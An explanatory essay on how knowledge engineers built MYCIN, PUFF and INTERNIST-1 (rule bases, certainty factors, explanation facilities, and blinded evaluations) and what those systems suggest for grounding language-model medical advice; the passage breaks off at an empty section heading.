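# What knowledge engineering from the expert systems era offers for grounding language-model advisors

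## What is knowledge engineering, and what does it mean to ground a language model's advice?

Knowledge engineering is the work of drawing out what experts know, structuring and encoding it so that a computer program can use it, and testing and maintaining the result. It began in the 1960s and 1970s, largely at Stanford University, with programs that gave specialist advice in chemistry and medicine, which came to be called expert systems. The engineers interviewed a specialist, wrote down what they learned as rules, ran the rules on real cases, and went back to the specialist when the output was wrong.

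Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give advice on many of the same questions. They learned from text, not from hand-written medical rules, and their builders are looking for ways to tie the advice to expert knowledge that a person can inspect. Knowledge engineers worked on a version of that problem for about twenty years.

### The two parts of an expert system

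Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, used the term "expert system" for programs that apply substantial knowledge of a specific area of expertise to solve problems. The best-known early example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on treating infections. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of its builders' 1984 book on the project, an expert system should, besides giving good answers, be understandable to people and flexible enough to take in new knowledge easily.

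Such a system has two main parts, a knowledge base that holds the facts and rules of the domain and an inference engine that applies them to a case. The engine is a general procedure that works the same way whatever the rules are about. A typical rule has the form "if A and B, then conclude C". Suppose the knowledge base contains "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". The engine can start from a known fact, A, and work forward to C. It can also start from the question of whether C is true, work back through both rules, and identify A as the fact it needs from the user.

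The MYCIN chapter mentions much older rules of this kind, on Babylonian tablets catalogued by about 650 BC that pair symptoms with prognoses in if-then entries. The tablets had no inference engine, so a human reader had to chain the rules together. Most of the rules in a medical knowledge base are heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but carry no guarantee. The chapter gives the example of opening a safe. Trying every combination is certain to work eventually, while listening for the tumblers is quicker but may fail.

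PUFF, a program for interpreting breathing tests, shows why it mattered to keep the rules separate from the engine. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described how his Stanford group built it with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. The engineers removed MYCIN's rules about infectious disease and kept its engine. They then worked through 100 cases with a lung physiologist and wrote 55 new rules, none of which appeared in a medical textbook. This took less than 50 hours of the physiologist's time. On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses matched an expert's about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the team required.

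One of the 55 rules concerns emphysema. It has four conditions:

- the patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways
- the patient has at least a mild defect in diffusion, the passage of gas from the lungs into the blood
- total lung capacity is at least 110 per cent of the predicted value
- the share of that capacity left in the lungs after breathing out fully is at least 10 points above prediction.

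If all four hold, PUFF concludes that there is strong evidence of emphysema, with a weight of 0.9.

A physiologist who has never programmed can read that rule and object to the figure of 110. An engineer can then change the figure and rerun the old cases without changing the engine. If the engineers had written the same judgement into ordinary program code, the physiologist would have found little they could read and object to, and changing one part of the code could have broken another.

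### The name, and what became of the field

The name "knowledge engineering" came out of an earlier Stanford project, DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum began in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The program worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. By Feigenbaum's account, he described it in 1968 to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, who called it "epistemological engineering", after the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Feigenbaum thought the phrase clever but unpronounceable and shortened it to "knowledge engineering". Michie later used the shorter name himself in *Knowledge Engineering* (Michie, 1973), which connected problem-solving methods with the organisation of large bodies of knowledge in machine memory. According to the MYCIN chapter, the term came into general use in about 1975.

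DENDRAL also gave the field its central belief, that a program's performance depends mainly on its knowledge of the subject and only secondarily on the power of its reasoning method. Feigenbaum's most striking evidence was the analysis of a single compound. With knowledge of mass spectrometry alone, a technique that breaks molecules into fragments and measures them, the program would have had to consider more than 1.25 million plausible structures. When the team added a simple theory for interpreting a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, only the correct structure remained.

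Around 1967 DENDRAL was accumulating knowledge so fast that it was becoming hard to change, and the team turned to rules to keep it flexible. MYCIN followed in the early 1970s and made the approach famous. By the 1980s companies were rushing to commercialise expert systems, and Japan had announced its national Fifth Generation project. In 1986 Bobrow and colleagues were already warning of unrealistic expectations. *Knowledge Engineering Using Large Language Models* (Allen, Stork and Groth, 2023) recounts that by the early 1990s it was clear that rule bases hand-written by skilled engineers were expensive to maintain and difficult to adapt. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) notes that rule-based systems no longer dominate research but remain important components of guideline engines and clinical decision support.

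Researchers still disagree about what caused the decline of expert systems. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) emphasizes labour, because people had to specify the knowledge bases by hand, which limited how far early systems could grow. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that if-then rules could capture only the shallowest and most regular layer of what experts know. A language model that drafts rules might remove the labour obstacle, but it will not help much if the expertise itself does not fit into rules. PUFF is some evidence against the most general form of the stronger claim, since its 55 rules reproduced a specialist's readings rather well. However, interpreting a breathing test is a narrow task with numerical inputs, and much of medicine is broader and relies on information that is not numerical.

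### How a language model produces advice

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them or more. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model's predictions better match real text, most of it from the web. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers.

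Suppose a patient types in her test results and asks whether they suggest emphysema. The model computes a likely continuation of her question, which may well be correct because the training text included a great deal of medicine. But no entry in the model corresponds to PUFF's rule. What the model has learned about lung capacity and emphysema exists only as a pattern across many parameters, which also contribute to its answers about asthma or tax law.

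This is why nobody can read or edit a model's knowledge item by item. An engineer can change PUFF's threshold from 110 to 115 by editing one number, but to change a language model's answers to patients about the same threshold, a developer has to retrain the model or add text to its prompt, then test whether those answers have changed and whether others have too. Researchers have techniques for locating and altering individual associations inside a model, but none of them produces a list that a lung specialist could review and approve.

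Allen and colleagues describe a line of work that treats the language model as a knowledge base. A user can query a language model like a knowledge base, but the model lacks the separation of knowledge from reasoning that made PUFF possible. The same parameters hold its knowledge and do its reasoning, so an engineer cannot remove what it knows about infectious diseases and keep the rest. Asking the model to explain itself does not fully make up for this. An expert system could list the rules it had applied, whereas a language model generates its explanation token by token, just as it generates its answer, so a convincing explanation does not prove that the model reached the answer that way.

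A language-model advisor is any system that uses a language model to give advice to professionals or the public. General chatbots already fill this role for a large share of Americans. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, 34 per cent said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25 per cent to work out what was causing symptoms and 15 per cent to help decide whether to see a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29 per cent of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17 per cent in June 2024. In the same poll, 44 per cent had little or no confidence that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false.

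In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February 2026, 39 per cent of physicians said they used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13 per cent in 2024. Only 17 per cent said they used it to assist with diagnosis. The survey covered all kinds of AI, so some of the diagnostic tools are probably not language models.

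### What grounding asks for

Grounding advice means making it depend, in a way that someone can check, on identified expert knowledge and on the facts of the case. The advice needs a source that a reader can find, such as a named guideline or a named expert's rule. Someone else must be able to retrace how the advice follows from the source. The advice also needs the facts about the patient that the source's recommendation depends on.

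PUFF met all three within its small domain. Feigenbaum printed the record of one patient with moderately severe to severe obstruction and a diffusion defect. Total lung capacity was 127 per cent of the predicted value, over the threshold of 110. The share of air left after breathing out was 21 points above prediction, over the threshold of 10. PUFF's report stated that these findings together indicated emphysema. A doctor who doubted this conclusion could trace it to the rule, compare each condition with a measurement, and take up any remaining disagreement with the physiologist.

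A language model could produce the same sentence without any of this support. A citation helps, but it only identifies the source. The cited guideline may not contain the recommendation, or may give it for a different kind of patient. An advisor can also quote a guideline accurately but give the wrong advice because it assumes something the patient never mentioned, such as that she is not pregnant.

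Developers are trying three main methods to supply what is missing. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents, such as clinical guidelines, and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. Guideline-constrained generation makes the answer follow a guideline's decision logic. Its strictest form encodes the guideline as rules that a separate program executes. Process supervision trains or selects a model by judging the steps of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision judges only the final answer.

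With any of these methods, whether the knowledge is right is a separate question from whether the advice follows from it. During PUFF's development, the physiologist who worked on it was sometimes surprised by wrong diagnoses that were, in Feigenbaum's words, "logical consequences of the existing rule set". The advice followed from the knowledge, but the knowledge was faulty. A language model can fail in the opposite way, by making a recommendation that departs from a correct, current guideline in its prompt.

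In an expert system, the engine largely guaranteed that the advice followed from the rules, so when PUFF misdiagnosed a patient whose data were correct, the engineers knew to look for the fault in the rules. A wrong answer from a language-model advisor is much harder to trace. The source may be out of date, the model may have misapplied it, or something learned in training may have overridden it, and engineers can't tell which from the answer alone.

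Right answers can also mislead. A model that gives the recommended treatment may have drawn it from the guideline in its prompt or from its training, and the difference will show only when the guideline changes. To check whether the advice depends on the source, a tester can hold the case fixed, alter the recommendation in the source, and see whether the advice changes too. PUFF's high rate of agreement with an expert's conclusions is good evidence that its rules captured expert judgement, but other evidence, such as what later happened to the patients, is needed to show whether that judgement about their lungs was correct.

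## How did MYCIN turn experts' rules into advice?

MYCIN advised physicians on antibiotics, at first for infections of the blood and later for meningitis as well. Physicians typically consulted it before the laboratory had identified the organism, so it had to work from partial results. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the Stanford team's accounts of how it did this. In one chapter, *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe divides the task into four decisions: which organisms, if any, are causing significant disease, what those organisms probably are, which drugs might work against them, and which drug or combination to recommend. The program had 200 rules for these decisions in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

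Another chapter, *Knowledge Engineering*, reproduces an example from the 1974 program in which a user types in a new rule, RULE200. It has five conditions:

- the culture, a sample in which the laboratory grew bacteria, came from the blood
- the organism is gram-negative, one of the two large groups that a standard dye separates
- it is rod-shaped
- it is anaerobic, meaning that it grows without oxygen
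- it probably entered the body through the gut.

If all five conditions hold, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.9, that the organism is bacteroides, a common gut bacterium. The user had typed "gram negative rod" as a single condition. The program split it into separate conditions for stain and shape, converted the rule into its internal form, and printed the rule back in English for approval.

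### From the goal to the question

MYCIN began every consultation by trying to apply the same rule to the patient, and the rest of the consultation followed from that attempt. The team called this rule, RULE092, the goal rule. Its premise was that some organism required therapy and that the program had also considered organisms not yet grown in a culture. Its action was to list the drugs that might work and pick the best.

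The engine worked backwards from the rule through an index. For each fact that a rule might need, such as the identity of an organism, the index listed every rule that could draw a conclusion about it. A simplified version of the opening goes like this:

1. The engine needs to know whether an organism requires therapy. The index gives two rules, one of which is RULE090, under which organisms associated with significant disease require therapy.
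2. The engine now needs to know whether the organism is significant. The index gives five rules for that. Under one of them, RULE038, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant.
3. To apply RULE038 the engine needs the site of the culture. The index has no rules for inferring a site, so the program asks the physician.

The search for the organism's identity ran the same way. The index led to a long list of rules, including RULE200, and MYCIN turned each condition whose truth was still unknown into a new goal or a new question. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* printed excerpts from a consultation about a 55-year-old man with a positive blood culture. The physician did not know the organism's identity but reported that it was a gram-negative rod. The program's 23rd question was where the organism had probably entered the body. The physician named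 the gut and rated the certainty of this answer at 6 out of 10.

MYCIN asked the physician for laboratory results first and turned to its rules only if the physician did not know them. It tried its rules first for matters that a clinician would also have to infer, such as whether an organism was a contaminant. The physician could always answer "unknown", and MYCIN then ignored any rule that depended on the missing fact.

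The engine checked a rule's conditions in order and dropped the rule at the first one that failed. If an organism had the wrong shape or stain, the physician did not have to answer the rule's remaining questions. The team later added a preview step that discarded a rule if any of its conditions was already known to be false. They also added a few rules that fired as soon as a relevant fact became known. One recorded that a male patient was not pregnant, so the program did not pursue questions about pregnancy. Physicians disliked it when basic questions did not come first, so Shortliffe made the program ask a standard set as soon as a new culture or organism came up.

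The program used RULE200's conclusion to index it under the identity of the organism, so nobody had to link it to the other rules by hand. From then on, the engine tried the rule whenever it needed to identify an organism. Because the engine always worked back from a goal, the physician could not direct the questioning. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, describes users' frustration when they knew that a fact the program had not yet asked for would make its current questions useless.

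### Choosing the drugs

The 55-year-old's consultation took about 50 questions. At the end of the diagnostic stage, the program listed four possible identities for his organism: E. coli, Klebsiella, Enterobacter and Klebsiella pneumoniae. It then used a different procedure to handle treatment.

For each organism, MYCIN stored a list of drugs and the probability that the organism would be sensitive to each. The probabilities came from Stanford's microbiology laboratory, and another hospital could replace them with its own. For bacteroides, the list gave 0.99 for clindamycin and chloramphenicol, 0.57 for erythromycin and 0.28 for tetracycline. If the laboratory had tested the organism taken from the patient, MYCIN used those results instead of the general probabilities.

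The program chose an apparent best drug for each likely identity. Among drugs within 0.05 of each other, which it treated as nearly equal, it preferred one the patient was already taking and otherwise followed the experts' ranking of relative efficacy. It then looked for a single drug that would cover several of the identities. Next, it applied ordinary rules about reasons not to use a drug, such as an allergy or, for tetracycline, the patient's age. If a rule excluded the first choice, the program ranked the drugs again. For the 55-year-old, it recommended gentamicin alone, which covered all four possible identities, at 119 mg every eight hours for ten days, with a note to change the dose in kidney failure.

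The early version of this procedure was mostly ordinary program code, with only the screening at the end written as rules. Shortliffe considered this a defect because the program could explain a decision only by retrieving the rules behind it, so it could not explain most of the drug choice.

### The arithmetic of certainty

MYCIN's experts rarely gave rules that held without exception. They said that a finding "suggests" an organism or "lends credence to" it. The team therefore gave every rule and stored fact a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1. A factor of 1 means the statement is definitely true, -1 means it is definitely false, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances out. MYCIN gave a physician's answer a factor of 1 unless the physician entered a lower one.

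MYCIN applied three operations to these numbers during a consultation. It gave a rule's premise the strength of its weakest condition. It then multiplied that strength by the rule's own factor to get the factor for the conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, it combined them as a + b(1 - a).

Suppose the laboratory has established the first four conditions of RULE200 with certainty, and the physician gives the gut a certainty of 8 out of 10 as the point of entry. The conditions then have values of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, so the premise has a strength of 0.8 and the rule gives bacteroides a factor of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If another rule also supports bacteroides with a factor of 0.4, the combined factor is 0.72 + 0.4 × (1 - 0.72) = 0.832, whichever rule is applied first.

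A rule also contributed nothing if any of its conditions had a certainty of 0.2 or below. With a 3 on the point of entry, RULE200 would still give bacteroides 0.27, but with a 2 it would give zero. The team chose this cutoff by trial and error. They defended it on the grounds that a very sick patient shows a little evidence for almost every disease, so without a cutoff the program would have asked many questions that could hardly affect the result.

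At first, a single rule against a conclusion could cancel out many rules in its favor. The original program added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives an example in which eight or nine supporting rules brought a hypothesis to 0.999. One contrary rule of 0.8 cut it to 0.199, just below the cutoff, so the program treated the hypothesis as unsupported. From about 1977, a new formula divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two totals, which raised the result in the same case to about 0.99.

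### What the numbers meant

To obtain a factor for a rule, the team in effect asked the expert how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion after learning that the premises were true. In the language of probability, for a hypothesis h and evidence e that supports it, the factor approximates

(P(h|e) - P(h)) / (1 - P(h))

Here P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) is the probability after it. The numerator is how much the probability rose and the denominator is the doubt beforehand, so the factor is the share of the doubt that the evidence removed. If the evidence raises an organism's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, it removes 0.6 of the initial 0.8 of doubt, which gives a factor of 0.75.

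A certainty factor measures a change in belief, so a program that uses it to rank hypotheses can get the order wrong. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a 1976 critique that the MYCIN team reprinted in their own book, Adams compared the hypothesis just described with one that rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The second is more probable, but its factor is only 0.5. The team replied that the problem fades when every hypothesis starts out improbable, because the factor is then close to the probability itself. That was a fair assumption for identifying an organism, since MYCIN had 120 to choose from, but it could not hold for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must start at 0.5 or more.

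Adams also showed that much of the scheme can be derived from ordinary probability theory, although its inventors had intended it as an alternative. The formula for combining supporting evidence follows if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another in the whole population, among patients for whom the hypothesis is true, and among those for whom it is false. Under those assumptions, the value an expert gives one finding limits the values the others can have. If a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11 and one finding has a value of 0.7, any other independent finding in its favour must have a value below 0.04, or the probability of the disease could exceed 1. An expert writing one rule at a time would not notice the conflict.

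David Heckerman found a cleaner interpretation in 1986. *The Certainty-Factor Model* explains that the factor can stand for a likelihood ratio, λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For supporting evidence, the conversion is (λ - 1)/λ. On this reading, the 0.9 in RULE200 means that the five findings are ten times as probable if the organism is bacteroides as if it is something else. The formula a + b(1 - a) is then equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios. In the worked example, 0.72 corresponds to a ratio of about 3.57 and 0.4 to a ratio of about 1.67. Their product is about 5.95, which converts back to 0.832.

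Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The second condition is nearly impossible to meet with 120 organisms. If the organism is not bacteroides, it could be any of 119 others, and one finding changes the odds on which of them it is, and so the odds on the next finding. Shortliffe and Buchanan had designed certainty factors to avoid the unrealistic independence assumptions of the simple Bayesian programs of the time, but Heckerman concluded that certainty factors made even stronger assumptions. *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity of Two Rule Based Belief Languages*, a New York University working paper, cites a more favourable result, that certainty factors and a Bayesian method rank hypotheses in the same order under certain independence assumptions, but this helps only where those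 assumptions are roughly true.

MYCIN's rules show how certainty factors could count the same evidence twice. RULE036 gives bacteroides a factor of 0.6 if the organism is a gram-negative anaerobic rod. RULE200 has the same three conditions and two more. If both were in the rule base as printed, RULE036 would apply whenever RULE200 did, and the program would count the stain, the shape and the growth without oxygen twice. The 0.72 from RULE200 would become 0.888 although the physician had reported nothing new. Heckerman compared this with hearing of a disaster on the radio, on television and in a newspaper. If all three reports come from one source, they should carry little more weight than one, but certainty factors treat them as independent.

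The team had created some of this overlap on purpose, because patients' records are often incomplete and several routes to a conclusion meant the program could still reach it when a test was missing. When all the data were present, the engine did not prevent double counting, so the rule writers had to combine dependent findings in a single rule where they could, and otherwise lower the certainty factors by hand.

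Many small items of evidence cause a related problem, even when they are separate. Each supporting rule removes part of the remaining doubt, so nine rules of 0.4, or about twenty of 0.2, are enough to reach 0.99. If every candidate has enough weak support, they all end up near 0.99 and the scores no longer rank them. The team reported that this never became serious for MYCIN, where only a few rules usually bore on any one conclusion.

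Heckerman traced these faults to the feature that made the rules so easy to edit. An engineer can add or remove a rule without looking at the others because each rule applies regardless of what else is known or how its premise came to be accepted. This is correct in logic but not for uncertain evidence. In his example, a man learns that his burglar alarm is ringing and infers a burglary. He then hears on the radio that there was an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. He should now be surer that the alarm rang and less sure that there was a burglar. A rule that infers burglary from the alarm can only raise his belief in both. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary does not solve the problem, because it would also apply on days when no alarm rang. Doctors face the same situation whenever two diseases can explain one symptom. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*,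 Heckerman and Shortliffe, who was one of MYCIN's inventors, later argued for replacing its arithmetic with belief networks, diagrams that record which facts depend directly on which others and use the laws of probability to update belief in them.

The factors also mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss, a problem that no change of formula would have fixed. One rule suggested treating burned patients for Pseudomonas but left out several other organisms that can also infect burns. The experts gave Pseudomonas extra weight so the program would not overlook it, because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A low factor could also simply mean that the expert doubted the rule. In *Major Lessons*, the team wrote that separate numbers for likelihood and utility would have made better sense in theory, but that the infectious disease experts were unwilling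 or unable to supply them. They conceded that their theoretical justification of certainty factors was "flawed" and described the model as a set of heuristics for combining uncertainty and utility.

The mixture mattered more than the algebra to a physician trying to check the advice. Each condition in RULE200 corresponds to a laboratory result or a clinical judgement about the patient, but the 0.9 corresponds to neither. Hospital records showing that only 70 per cent of such organisms were bacteroides would not prove the number wrong, because it was never purely an estimate of frequency.

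### How much the exact numbers mattered

In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how far MYCIN's advice depended on its certainty factors. They ran ten meningitis cases repeatedly, rounding all the rules' factors to coarser and coarser scales. The original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1. With only two steps, every positive factor became 0, 0.5 or 1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results.

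| Steps on the scale | Cases (of ten) in which the list of organisms changed | Cases in which the therapy changed too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even on the crudest scale, the list of organisms changed in nine cases but the treatment stayed the same in seven. According to the chapter, MYCIN's chains of inference were short and most conclusions came from a single rule, so the program seldom had to combine factors. The recommendation also covered a group of leading candidates, and one antibiotic often works against many organisms. Adams had offered a similar explanation for the program's success and warned that the model could not do as well in many other fields.

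Not everyone on the project expected this result. Victor Yu, who was developing the meningitis rules in 1976, assigned factors in steps of 0.05, many of them below the 0.2 cutoff, and relied on small clues adding up. Clancey objected that a rule too weak to matter by itself was not an independent piece of knowledge. Yu answered that the meningitis rules, at least, were sensitive to the numbers. The 1979 test is evidence against his view, since the ten-step scale erased the 0.05 distinctions without changing the treatment in any case, but it covered only ten cases. The test also compared MYCIN only with itself, so it shows that the advice was stable but not whether it was right. To examine that, the team asked specialists to judge the advice.

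### WHY and HOW

Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY to see the reason for it, or HOW to see where an earlier conclusion had come from. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. In reply to WHY, it displays RULE037, the rule it is trying to apply. The display lists three conditions already established, that the organism is gram-negative, is a rod, and can grow with or without oxygen. The condition still open is that the infection did not begin in hospital. If that holds, there is evidence of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

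A second WHY moves one level up in the reasoning. The program needs the organism's family to determine its identity, and it displays RULE003, which links the two. The physician can keep entering WHY until the explanation reaches the decision to treat. HOW shows the evidence behind a conclusion. If the physician asks how the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites RULE027 and the factor of 0.8 that the rule produced. If the physician asks about the stain, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

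The program drew these answers from the history tree, a record it built as it ran. Each entry was a goal, such as the identity of the organism. The entry listed any question the program asked to reach that goal and the rules it tried, and noted whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. When a rule needed another fact, the program added that fact as a new goal below the current one. It answered WHY by reading up the tree and HOW by reading down it.

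The record of failed rules also let the program explain why it had not reached a conclusion. In van Melle's example, a physician asks why it ruled out streptococcus. The program names RULE033, which could have identified streptococcus, and reports that the rule's second condition was already known to be false because the organism was not round.

MYCIN also generated its English wording from the rules. The team built every rule from a library of about 60 basic functions, each with a template that had blanks for its arguments. To display a rule, the program filled in the templates, so there was no separate explanatory text that an engineer might forget to update. If someone changed the 0.9 in RULE200 to 0.7, both the next calculation and the next explanation would use 0.7. The physician saw the reasoning that had produced the advice, but not the medical reasons for believing the rules.

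### Disease profiles instead of rules

MYCIN's rules ran from findings to causes, but Heckerman pointed out that experts are usually more comfortable judging in the other direction, from a disease to the symptoms it produces. Two other medical programs stored much of their knowledge that way: INTERNIST-1, which a University of Pittsburgh team began in the 1970s to cover all of internal medicine, and DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital introduced in the 1980s. Both keep a profile of each disease that lists its findings, with one number for how often patients with the disease have the finding and another for how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The program compares the patient's findings with the profiles and ranks the diseases by how well they fit. To add a disease, an editor writes a new profile, which makes it practical to cover hundreds of diseases. A physician can see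 which findings fit a disease and which do not, but has no chain of rules to follow with WHY and HOW. A profile also weighs its findings largely one by one, so it cannot easily express a judgement like RULE200, in which five findings together point to one organism.

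## How good was the advice, and why was it so little used?

MYCIN's developers formally tested its advice three times, each time using the opinion of infectious disease specialists as the standard. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, explains why they did not use patient outcomes. People with severe infections sometimes die despite the best available treatment or recover despite the wrong one. It also seemed unfair to mark the program wrong when the laboratory eventually grew a rare organism that no expert would have suspected. The team therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

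In the first study, which Shortliffe reported in 1974, five Stanford specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with blood infections. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from other centres, reviewed 15 cases. Approval was about 75 per cent in both studies, which disappointed the team, who had wanted 90 per cent before physicians used the program on patients. But nobody knew what a human specialist would have scored, and the judges were aware that they were rating a computer. One judge objected that the program had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

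### The blinded meningitis study

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) dealt with both problems by mixing the program's prescriptions with those of people. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The set had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections, and no more than three cases could be viral. In six of the ten, the first smear of the spinal fluid had shown no organisms.

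The team ran a summary of each case through MYCIN and gave the same summary to eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. The treatment the hospital had given brought the total to ten prescriptions per patient.

Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, then judged the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. For each patient, the judges first wrote the treatment they would choose. They then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two ratings counted as approval, and each prescriber received 80 ratings.

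| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which most judges approved (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
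| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65 per cent, against a mean of 55.5 per cent for the five faculty specialists. In the three cases where it did not win a majority of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half of them wanted two drugs. The hospital's own physicians never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

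The study is good evidence that a few hundred rules could match specialists on hard cases picked by an outsider. It does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80, and those ratings covered only ten prescriptions. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, but it treated the judges as the sample, so it gives little indication of how the ranking would change with ten other patients. Ten cases are also too few to measure how often rare, dangerous mistakes occur. Even if the ten had been a random sample, a program that missed a treatable organism in a quarter of all cases would have about a 6 per cent chance of getting through them without a miss.

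Yu and colleagues said the study's main limitation was its small number of cases, and explained that they could not ask busy specialists to rate more than 100 prescriptions. They also reported that tests on several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence.

### How much the specialists disagreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reexamined the ratings to see how often the judges agreed. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that two judges chosen at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1 per cent of the time. If the judges had approved prescriptions at random, at the same overall rate, they would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither approval nor rejection had a two-thirds majority.

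Letsinger could not trace the disagreement to a few odd cases or prescribers. Differences in strictness did not explain it either, since pairs of judges with similar approval rates agreed no more often than other pairs. He found slight signs of rival schools of thought, but they were too weak to explain much. Some judges also contradicted themselves. In 15 instances a judge rejected a treatment identical to their own, and in 22 a judge gave different ratings to the same treatment from different prescribers, possibly because the doses differed.

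He also scored the judges by matching each judge's own treatment to one of the ten prescriptions and counting how many of the other judges had accepted it. The judges' mean score was 69.9 per cent, and half of them scored higher than the best of the ten prescribers. By this measure, MYCIN performed about as well as a typical national expert, and almost no one could have reached the 90 per cent the team had originally wanted.

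The human scores make blinded rating useful, because without them 65 per cent would look like a poor result. But the more the judges disagree, the closer every prescriber's score moves to the middle, and the harder it becomes to tell good advice from mediocre. Written scoring criteria, which developers now use to grade language models, can make judges more consistent, but they don't show which of two disagreeing specialists is right.

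### Diagnosing across internal medicine

The MYCIN team had covered meningitis, a small field, in detail. INTERNIST-1, the disease-profile program from Pittsburgh, attempted all of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers tested it on difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969 (*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, 1982). A visiting discussant had worked through each case in public before the pathologist revealed the diagnosis.

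The 19 cases included 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, counting those it ranked first without reaching a definite conclusion. The hospital's clinicians got 28 and the discussants 35. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while the clinicians and the discussants each named 13.

These scores overstate how well the program would do as a general adviser. The team had reviewed 42 cases and dropped 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base. The knowledge base had already taken 15 person-years to build and held more than 500 diseases, and the team estimated that it covered 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a patient has three of them, even the higher figure gives only a 42 per cent chance that the knowledge base includes all three.

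INTERNIST-1's most common error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, and attributed the patient's low potassium to that disorder. Low potassium helps bring on the disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not yet reliable enough for clinical use.

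Twelve years later, *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner and colleagues, 1994) compared the commercial programs DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians prepared 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The correct diagnosis appeared on the program's list of possible diagnoses in 52 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the program. Only 19 to 37 per cent of the diagnoses on an average list were relevant, and each program left out more than half of those the experts had thought reasonable. Each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of. A physician who could recognise those two would benefit, but someone without that knowledge would have a long list and no good way to sort it.

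### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

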